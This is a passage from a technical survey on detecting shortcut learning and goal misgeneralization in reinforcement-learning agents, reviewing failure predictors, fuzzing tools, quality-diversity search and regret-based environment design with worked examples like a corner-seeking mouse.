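A feature that an agent learns early can stop it from learning a later one. Brown and Young trained an agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses. It valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses, and its preference for red became stronger. On average, the same thing happened whenever the two goals shared a feature, and in those cases reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. The order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

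Some agents' scores didn't dip when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Such an agent already collects the reward, so further training does little to make it learn anything else about the object. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent and one type of network, but the pattern held across many combinations of goals.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) works out a mechanism of this kind for networks that learn to classify labelled examples. Write $m$ for how confidently the network gives the right answer on an example, with $m=0$ meaning undecided. Under the usual training loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the example pushes on the network's weights with a force proportional to

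$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At $m=0$ this is 0.5. Once a quickly learned feature has brought $m$ up to 5, it is about 0.007, so the example contributes roughly 75 times less to learning a second feature. In a small experiment with two-dimensional data, shifting the points slightly made one coordinate enough to separate the classes, and the network then ignored the other. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies helped. The proof covers two features in a simplified network. Reinforcement learning uses a different update, so the result applies to agents only by analogy, though Brown and Young consider their results consistent with it.

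A cue can also stay hidden after the network has learned it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple classifier in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed weight from an answer's total. Suppose the intended feature has weight 1 and two spurious cues have weight 2 each. Reversing either cue alone gives a total of $1+2-2=1$, so the answer stays right, but reversing both gives $1-2-2=-3$, so the answer is wrong. A tester who breaks one regularity at a time will see no failures, although the spurious cues carry four fifths of the weight.

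Alavi found the same effect in a deep network trained to tell cats from dogs, with eight artificial cues added to the pictures. A test that changed one cue at a time and counted how often the network's answer changed detected none of the cues in three of five training runs. A test that measured how much the network's confidence changed detected all eight. This suggests recording shifts in a game-playing agent's action probabilities as well as its failures.

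Removing a strong cue reveals weaker ones. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network classified birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a watermark as a second, weaker cue. In one run, an automated search found the watermark only after Alavi randomised the backgrounds and retrained the network. Randomising the backgrounds also made the network rely more on the watermark. Its accuracy on images where only the watermark pointed to the wrong answer fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

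*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes a cue that, unlike these, nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese text across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network often misclassified other objects as cartons. Researchers had already studied background and texture as shortcuts in this collection. Li and colleagues also found that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another.

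A search with a trained agent therefore has to proceed in rounds. The designer finds a cue, randomises it in the generator, retrains the agent and searches again, so each round requires a full training run. In Alavi's simple model, the search finds the cues in order of strength, and the rounds can stop once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining cues together. A designer can't apply that rule to unnamed cues, because their weights are unknown.

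### What one clean agent shows

Some of what an agent learns depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that changing only the random seed could alter a model's behaviour on stress tests while leaving its ordinary test score intact. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw it in agents too. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

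If a fraction $p$ of seeds produces agents that rely on a cue, the chance that $n$ independently trained agents all avoid it is $(1-p)^n$. If ten agents all avoid the cue, $p$ could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With only one such agent, $p$ could be as high as 95%. If one seed in 512 produces the reliance, a tester would need about 1,530 agents to have a 95% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the tests would detect the reliance in any agent that had it.

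Training more agents from different seeds doesn't solve the problem of hidden cues, because many networks rely on the same ones. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which cues such as colour, shape and size predicted the answer equally well. Networks of different types or with different starting weights largely relied on the same cues. A hundred agents may therefore all use the strongest regularity in a generator and none may use the next one.

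Teney and colleagues look for weaker cues without first identifying the strong one. They train several models together and penalise any two whose answers respond to the same small changes in the input. A second penalty keeps the models from relying on changes that wouldn't occur in realistic images. The models learned useful features that ordinary training had ignored. In one test, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the picture. These were image models, and training several agents this way would multiply the compute required. Somebody would also have to decide which of the models used the right features, because their scores on the training data can't show this.

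## Searching the generator's own levels for failures

Premise 2 requires levels in which the regularity breaks, and sometimes the generator already makes a few. Suppose the mouse's generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner in all but one of every 10,000 levels. Training on so few exceptions would do little to stop the mouse from running to the corner, but a tester who finds one can use it to expose the habit without changing the generator.

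The exceptions usually have to be rare, because training on enough of them removes the habit. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of the training levels mostly removed it. But an agent that trains on a fixed sample of levels may never meet an exception. Under the usual Procgen protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels, so a pattern that breaks in 1 level in 1,000 has an 82% chance of holding in all of them.

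### The cost of random testing

The simplest search runs the agent on fresh levels until it fails. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of them, the first failure takes $1/p$ episodes on average, and the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

If 1 in 10,000 levels fails, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 30,000 levels.

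Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how many episodes it takes to see a failure in agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent of five fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent was trained on. Most people test for much less time than they train, so they would probably have concluded that this agent never falls.

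### Failure predictors trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues' alternative uses records that training produces anyway. A half-trained agent fails far more often than a finished one, so it supplies many more examples of failure to learn from. The method has four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting level, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails at nearly everything.
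2. Train a network on these records to estimate the probability that an agent at a given stage fails on a given level. This network is the failure predictor.
3. Draw a large batch of new levels from the generator and score each one with the predictor, which costs far less than running the agent.
4. Run the finished agent on the highest-scoring level. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and try again.

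They tested this on the humanoid and on a driving simulator, where a level is the shape of a track and a failure is a collision with a wall. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 in driving and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. Across five agents, the median reduction was 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

Choosing the best of $n$ random levels can reduce the number of agent runs needed to find a failure by at most a factor of $n$, because if a random level makes the agent fail with probability $p$, the best of $n$ does so with probability at most $np$. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 1,000 levels for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, so the median humanoid search generated about 330,000 levels but ran the agent on only 33 of them. This helps a lot when running the agent takes most of the compute, but it doesn't help with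 exceptions so rare that the generator is unlikely to produce one in the whole search.

Finding one failure quickly is also different from finding every kind. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate. Their procedure runs high-scoring levels more often than the generator would produce them, then corrects for the imbalance:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(\theta_t)}{Q(\theta_t)}\,c_t.$$

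Here $P(\theta_t)$ is how likely the generator is to produce level $\theta_t$, $Q(\theta_t)$ is how likely the search is to choose it, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If the predictor underestimated the probability of some kind of failure, the search would occasionally choose an example of it with a very large weight, which would distort the estimate.

For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. This is good evidence that the predictor covers the common kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues take it as evidence that the predictor covers all kinds, but the estimate could miss a kind that made up a tenth of all failures and still be well within a factor of three.

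### Shortcuts that strengthen during training

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case in which the probability of failing on level $\theta$ at training stage $k$ splits into two factors:

$$f(\theta,k)=g(\theta)\,h(k).$$

In the idealized case, training makes the agent more reliable in the same proportion on every level, so the hardest levels for a weak agent are still the hardest for a strong one. The paper acknowledges that real agents don't follow this pattern exactly, and that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

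A shortcut can violate the assumption. Suppose a half-trained mouse wanders and misses the cheese in 30% of levels, wherever the cheese is. The finished mouse runs straight to the corner, so its failure rate is zero when the cheese is there and nearly 100% when it is not. No single factor $h$ can turn 30% into both rates. A predictor trained on the half-trained mouse's results would score the two kinds of level equally, so it would rank them no better than chance.

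The predictor receives the stage of training, so in principle it could learn that failures with displaced cheese become more common over time. But it would have few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid predictor on about 200,000 episodes, which would include about 20 exceptions if they occurred in 1 level in 10,000.

The best evidence on how such a shortcut develops comes from a mouse-and-cheese experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026). The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent's behaviour went through three phases, with sharp changes between them. At first it moved up or left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally,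 it went directly to the cheese.

The shortcut strengthened before it faded, but Uesato and colleagues' assumption would still have held fairly well between the first two phases. An agent that only moves up and left misses cheese below it or to its right, whether it drifts or marches, so a predictor trained on the drifting agent would have directed a tester to levels where the marching agent also fails. The assumption is more likely to fail when a shortcut appears late in training and has no weaker form earlier. Elliott and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often that happens. It also included so many distinguishing levels that training eventually removed the shortcut. If those levels had been rare, the agent might have stayed in the second phase.

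### Climbing towards failure

Scoring random levels makes no use of the predictor's scores for levels that are nearly bad enough. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that alters levels to raise their predicted chance of failure. The predictor acts as a surrogate, which takes less computation than running the agent.

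In its simplest form, Indago uses hill climbing. It starts from a random level or one that the agent failed during training, makes several slightly altered copies, keeps the version on which the agent is predicted to be most likely to fail, and repeats until time runs out. It runs the agent only after this search ends. It can choose what to alter by calculating how strongly each level parameter affects the prediction, then changing the most influential one in the direction that makes failure more likely. A second version uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of levels and combines parts of different levels as well as altering them.

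Every altered level must satisfy the same validity rules as the training levels. In the parking task, for example, no parked car may occupy the target space. Indago therefore stays within the generator's rules but doesn't depend on the generator to produce a rare combination, so the ceiling on Uesato and colleagues' savings doesn't apply to it.

Biagiola and Tonella had each method propose 100 levels for a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a driving agent. Random levels caused about one failure in each task. Uesato and colleagues' ranking method caused 13, 1 and 5 failures, respectively. Hill climbing, which started from old failures and changed the most influential parameter each time, caused 13, 3 and 11, about 50% more in total. A genetic algorithm caused 27, 4 and 42, but its failures were less varied. After further training, the agents could handle all the levels they had failed,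 so the levels weren't impossible.

Indago achieved this with poor predictors. On held-out training records, the driving predictor caught only 12% of the failures, and only a quarter of its alarms were correct. Such weak guidance was evidently enough to find more failures, but it is less useful for finding unnamed regularities, because nothing steers the search towards a kind of failure that the predictor doesn't detect.

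They also tested agents whose old failures had mostly stopped working as tests. They simplified the training levels, which left only 17 recorded failures in parking and 13 in driving, and trained the surrogate to predict near misses instead, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Indago then caused 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks, while replaying the old failures caused 1, 1 and 2. Near misses help reveal clumsy behavior, but an agent that relies on a shortcut may not produce any. For example, a mouse that runs to the corner shows no sign of trouble when the cheese is there.

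### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an old method of software testing that feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies it to agents. It keeps a pool of starting situations and repeatedly picks one, alters it slightly and runs the agent. It is more likely to pick situations where a small change makes a large difference to the total reward. It adds the altered situation to the pool if the agent earned less than before, or if a statistical model rates the run as unlike earlier runs.

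Searching for large differences in reward seems well suited to finding shortcuts. If the generator's rules allow the cheese to move one square out of the corner, that move can cut a corner-seeking mouse's return from 0.73 to zero. Searching for novelty has done less well. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code and rebuilt the tool. In most of their comparisons, a version without the novelty model found more faults than the version with it.

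He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, proposed a cheaper measure of novelty for their tool, CureFuzz. It uses two small neural networks. One, $T$, has random weights that never change, and the other, $P$, learns to copy its output on every state the agent visits. The novelty of a state $s$ is the copying error,

$$E(s)=\lVert T(s)-P(s)\rVert^2,$$

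which is small for familiar kinds of state and large for unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz averages this over a run and weighs it against the chance of a crash when choosing what to alter next. In He and colleagues' own tests, it found more crashes, of more kinds, than the previous best method.

A later comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), had less favorable results. It gave five fuzzers and plain random testing 12 hours each on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walking on two legs over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and driving in simulated city traffic (CARLA). It counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent could complete the same level. A program grouped the crashes by the agent's movements, and the last column below gives the number of groups.

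| Method | What guides the search | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes | Kinds of crash in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | Sensitivity to small changes | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | Curiosity | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | A generative model that produces unusual levels | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
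| SeqDivFuzz | Abandoning runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | Keeping a varied archive of behaviours | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and found more crashes than CureFuzz on all three, in large part because it was faster. On BipedalWalker, it ran about 445,000 levels in the time CureFuzz took to run 87,000.

The agents' very different failure rates may explain why these results seem to contradict the large reduction in testing that Uesato and colleagues reported. Kang and colleagues' walking agent failed on 1.6% of random levels, about one in 60, whereas Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Guiding the search helps little when random testing already finds a failure every few seconds. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the fuzzers find the rare exceptions needed to expose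 a surviving shortcut.

For finding regularities, the number of kinds of crash matters more than the number of crashes, since a hundred crashes with one cause expose one fault. Ranking the methods by kinds completely changes their order in CARLA, where MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds. The CARLA figures varied widely between the five repeated runs, so the exact order means little. A more reliable result is that the methods found their crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. None of them can have come close to finding every crash, because one that did would have overlapped heavily with the rest.

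A fuzzer also has to count the right thing as a failure. CureFuzz looks for catastrophes and explicitly excludes runs that merely earn a low reward, so it would not have flagged the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and reached the end wall unharmed.

### Keeping the worst level of each kind

Quality-diversity search aims for varied results as well as good ones. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a method called MADRID to test TiZero, a team of football-playing agents. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier systems by a large margin.

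A level here is a starting position for the ball and 20 players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each level to a cell by the ball's position. It keeps a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. This archive of 8,160 cells starts with random levels. MADRID then repeatedly picks a stored level, shifts the ball and players slightly, and finds the new level's cell. It stores the new level there if the cell is empty or if TiZero does worse on the new level than on the one already there.

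"Worse" means higher regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Nobody knows the best achievable play in football, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy $\pi_R$ and plays both it and TiZero, $\pi_T$, against TiZero:

$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta)=V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

A goal for the first-named team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. Play lasts at most 128 steps, and MADRID averages the scores from four repetitions because the game involves chance.

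On random levels, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies, but a nominally weaker policy outperformed it on around 90% of the levels MADRID found. That figure isn't a failure rate, because the search kept the levels where TiZero looked worst. Some of the scores are also partly due to luck, since each cell keeps the level with the highest average over just four games. The recordings are more convincing, because they show TiZero's players passing to teammates who were plainly offside and sometimes shooting into their own goal.

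One of the weaknesses looks very much like a learned regularity. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. An opponent who ran slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored. TiZero trained by playing against itself, so it may rarely have faced a slow opponent. MADRID found this weakness without anyone specifying running speed as something to test.

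The archive does depend on a list, however, because its axes are named features. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ball's position, so MADRID guarantees variety only in where the ball is. If one flaw produces the highest regret wherever the ball is, it can fill every cell and displace levels that would have revealed a different flaw. The players' positions vary freely within each cell, so MADRID can still find a failure that depends on an unlisted feature, which a named-feature audit can't, but the archive doesn't preserve a level for revealing a different failure. Kang and colleagues list hand-made descriptions of behaviour as a weakness of QDFuzz, which works on the same principle, and suggest learning the descriptions automatically.

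MADRID also placed the players freely, so some of its levels may lie outside anything TiZero met in training. That freedom may have helped.

### Regularities without exceptions

None of these searches can expose a regularity that holds in every level the generator can make. A tester could run the corner-seeking mouse on all 24 levels of the original five-by-five generator and see no failures, so even a predictor that makes failures 3,100 times easier to find would not help.

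The regularity may lie in the length of the episodes rather than the layout. Shah and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by eating apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both the shield and itself. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learns to collect shields. In longer episodes it keeps collecting them after the monsters are gone, and eats fewer apples as a result. Training on 100-step episodes removed this behaviour. A tester who rearranged the apples, shields and monsters but kept to 25 steps would rarely see the fault. The tester would need to run longer episodes than the training set-up produced to find it.

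## Searching by regret and editing levels the generator never makes

If the generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner of every level, a tester needs another source of levels, and the obvious one is altered copies of the generator's own. Most alterations expose nothing, since a mouse that heads for the corner can still reach the cheese after a wall is added, so the tester needs a score for deciding which altered levels to keep and alter further. The most developed methods, designed to train better agents, use regret as the score, which MADRID also used to find weaknesses in a football team. The same search can find levels that expose a shortcut.

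### Why regret works better than low return

In symbols, the regret of a policy on a level is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose a corner-seeking mouse starts in the centre of the five-by-five grid. With the cheese in the top-left corner, four steps away, the mouse earns 0.73. No policy could do better, so its regret is 0. With the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the best possible return is still 0.73, but the mouse goes to the top-left corner and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.73. If walls surround the cheese, the mouse also earns nothing, but no policy could reach the cheese, so its regret is 0.

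A search for low returns would score the bottom-right level and the walled-off level the same, although only the bottom-right one exposes the shortcut. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed that a level-building program rewarded when the agent gets low returns tends to build mazes with unreachable goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect in 13-by-13 mazes. About 18% of the mazes from their usual generator were unsolvable, but under most training distributions, around 80% of the mazes stored by a search for low returns were unsolvable. Agents trained on those stored mazes did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner.

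Another advantage of regret is that, with discounting, the search favours levels with short solutions, where a person can easily see the mistake. If the cheese is directly below the mouse, the best possible return is 1, so a mouse that sets off for the corner has a regret of 1.

### From replaying levels to editing them

Dennis and colleagues called their approach unsupervised environment design. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the main agent, a second agent and a network that builds levels. The level-builder's reward is the second agent's score minus the main agent's, which serves as an estimate of regret. An unsolvable maze gives it no reward because both agents fail. But level-building networks proved hard to train, and many later methods select from random levels instead.

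*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) proposed scoring every level the agent has played and returning more often to those with high scores or those it hasn't played for a long time. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned this into a search for regret. At each round, their method does one of two things at random:

1. It draws new levels from the generator, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates the regret. Levels with high estimates go into a store of fixed size and displace those with low ones.
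2. It draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.

The agent never trains on levels straight from the generator. Jiang and colleagues argue that such training would bias it towards policies that do well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones.

This method can store only levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds editing to this method. After training on stored levels, ACCEL makes small random edits to them, runs the agent on the edited copies and stores those with high estimated regret. In the paper's mazes, the edits added or removed walls and moved the goal. Agents trained this way solved 53% of mazes far larger than any they had trained on, compared with 25% for agents trained by replay alone.

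ACCEL relies on regret varying smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. This holds only partly when the agent has learned a shortcut. A competent corner-seeking mouse has no regret on any level with the cheese in the corner, however the edits rearrange the walls. Its regret jumps when an edit moves the cheese elsewhere. Regret therefore can't guide the search to the first level that breaks the pattern, but once the search has one, it can quickly make many more.

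### What the theorems promise

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare ordinary training with minimax expected regret, which trains the agent to minimise its regret on the levels where that regret is highest.

Their first theorem is the general version of the result that ordinary training may accept a proxy-following policy when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. It also puts a figure on the damage. With returns from 0 to 1, a share $\beta$ of $C$-distinguishing levels in the deployment distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ and all other levels non-distinguishing, the accepted policy may satisfy

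$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C.$$

In the five-by-five example, $\beta=0.94$ and $C$ can be 0.4, so such a mouse would lose more than 0.37 per level on average.

The second theorem concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible:

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon.$$

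For every deployment distribution on the level space, such a policy satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear, because the search may use any level in the space, however rarely the generator makes it. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could then in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, including those in deployment. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible distribution must have worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

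Someone testing a finished agent needs only its maximum regret over levels. If that maximum is at most $\varepsilon$, then no proxy goal can cause more than $\varepsilon$ regret on any level in the space, whether or not anyone has identified the regularity behind it.

The theorem also assumes a trustworthy reward, the ability to run distinguishing levels, and a search that finds the worst levels. If the search falls short by $\eta$, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$. The agent must also see the whole level. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a level where hidden information keeps every policy's return at or below 0.7 out of 1, so regret can't fall below 0.3. An agent could then lose 0.3 to a shortcut on every other level without raising its worst-case regret.

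Training may also never reach such a policy. The guarantees of Dennis and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only if the agent and the search settle into an equilibrium, in which neither can improve by changing alone. Monette and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to an approximate local equilibrium, but the proof assumes a fixed, finite set of levels, so it doesn't cover levels outside that set.

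### Three maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three tasks. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the agent may learn to go to the dish instead. The third adapts Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training, $\alpha$, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate runs at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.

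Agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys-and-chests tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that mostly fixed the problem in CoinRun would have been too little in two of the three tasks. The agents that misgeneralized kept their skills. They still did well on ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

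Longer training helped only slightly. In the dish task with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The dish results depend on a deliberate bias in the agent's input, which repeated the dish's position six times and included the cheese's only once. Without the repetition, every method was fairly robust.

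Regret-based methods mostly generalized correctly with far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them did so when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested. The settings imply that a corner-task run at the lowest share would generate about 1.6 million new levels, about 16 of them distinguishing. In ordinary training, the agent would see about as many distinguishing levels without learning from them, whereas ACCEL kept them and made edited copies.

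This is strong evidence that regret can amplify very rare exceptions. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, even some agents trained with the more advanced methods reliably did badly at certain positions.

### When the regret estimate shares the agent's mistake

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which could be computed in these experiments. In the two cheese tasks, a program found the shortest path. In the keys-and-chests task, it checked 21,600 possible orders of collection. Such a solver must encode the intended task, but its author doesn't need to know about any spurious regularity. Where someone can write one, it is therefore well suited to finding regularities no one thought to check.

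Usually nobody can calculate the best possible return on a level, so the search has to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an estimate that subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has earned there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with only three chests, so its highest return was far below the true best, and the search missed the levels it needed.

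Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a broader problem with two common estimates of regret, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss. On 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and positive value loss often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Regret itself worked well where they could compute it. They proposed replacing the estimates with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability favours levels that the agent solves about half the time, and training with it produced better agents than training with the regret estimates in four domains.

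A score that helps training can be useless for finding shortcuts. A corner-seeking mouse that misses the cheese every time has $p=0$, so its learnability score is 0, the same as for an unsolvable maze. Monette and colleagues extend learnability to other kinds of reward by using the variance of the return, which is also 0 when the agent always fails in the same way. The table shows how each score would treat a solvable level on which a shortcut always fails.

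| Score | What it measures | Result when the shortcut always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | Best possible return minus the agent's own | High |
| Second agent, as in PAIRED | How much better another agent does | High only if the other agent lacks the shortcut |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | Highest return so far minus the return the agent predicts | No higher than 0 unless the agent once succeeded |
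| Positive value loss | How far results exceed the agent's predictions | Usually low |
| Learnability | Success rate times failure rate | 0 |
| Maximised negative advantage | How far results fall below the agent's best prediction along the way | 0 unless the agent has solved the level at least once |

The last score comes from Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They tested it in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, which makes a few levels much harder than the rest. Level replay did extremely poorly with the two older estimates, but with the new one it outperformed all the existing methods they compared.

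The raw version of this score might be good at finding levels where a shortcut fails. If a mouse confidently predicts reward in the corner and finds nothing there, the level scores high because the result falls far below the prediction. But confident predictions also give unsolvable levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. This rule removes unsolvable levels, but also levels where a shortcut always fails. A tester could drop the rule and check solvability another way.

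*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a different signal, the error of a network that predicts what the agent will see next. It combines this with a measure of how much training on one level helps on others. After the same number of updates, the average share of test mazes solved was 22% higher than with ACCEL, and training took 6% more computing time. But moving the cheese doesn't change how the mouse moves, so prediction error may not reveal a shortcut of this kind.

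*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret "a fundamental challenge" for the field. Researchers mostly judge new regret estimates by how well they train agents, so this work doesn't show which estimate would best expose a shortcut in an already trained agent.

### The choice of edits

When $\alpha=0$, even exact regret is no help unless an edit can break the pattern. The edits in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments moved the walls and the mouse but never the cheese. ACCEL could therefore copy a distinguishing level but never create one from an ordinary level. In an appendix, they compared these edits with three alternatives, each using sequences of 12 edits. For the corner task, the alternatives were:

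- The last edit put the cheese in a random place with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise. This did worse than never moving the cheese, probably because copies of rare exceptions usually reverted to the corner.
- Each edit had a 1-in-12 chance of repositioning the cheese in that way. The results fell between those of the previous version and the original edits.
- The last edit always put the cheese in a random place. This filled the store with distinguishing levels at every value of $\alpha$, including 0, with both exact and estimated regret.

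Only the last version can create a distinguishing level when $\alpha=0$. It succeeded because its designers knew the cheese's position was the problem and wrote an edit to change it. The corresponding edit for the keys-and-chests task chooses with equal probability between 3 keys with 10 chests and 10 keys with 3 chests, the two arrangements under study. The experiment shows that a search can exploit the right edit, but not that someone unaware of the pattern would have included that edit.

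The limitation is general. Let $\Theta_0$ be the generator's range and $E$ the set of edits. The search can reach only the levels

$$\Theta_E=\{e_k(\cdots e_1(\theta)\cdots):\theta\in\Theta_0,\ e_i\in E,\ k\ge 0\}.$$

If a pattern holds in every generated level and every edit preserves it, then by induction it holds in every level of $\Theta_E$. Searching longer or estimating regret better will not find an exception. The second theorem still applies, but only to deployment levels inside $\Theta_E$. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit in a method for designing training environments, where the initial environment and the edits together determine the whole search space, and constraints then remove some of the results.

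An unstated assumption in the generator can therefore also limit the editor. Suppose the generator's code always puts the cheese in the corner, so the file describing each level has no entry for the cheese's position. An editor that changes only the entries in the file can't move the cheese. The same people may well write both programs, and a validity check copied from the generator could make the editor reject the levels that would expose the pattern.

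Some restrictions on editing levels are deliberate. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) describes a program that fixes broken game levels by editing their tiles. Its designers barred it from adding or deleting gold, because otherwise it could fix a level with unreachable gold by removing the gold. This makes sense for repair, but a search with the same rule could never reveal that an agent relies on the amount of gold.

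The choice of parameters can have the same effect. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained two-legged walkers on terrain described by either eight numbers or five. The five-number version couldn't describe stairs, so no edit could add them. Walkers trained on that version with ACCEL completed 12% of test levels with stairs, against 44% with stumps, 61% with pits and 73% with rough ground. Stairs may just be harder, so these figures don't show how much the omission mattered.

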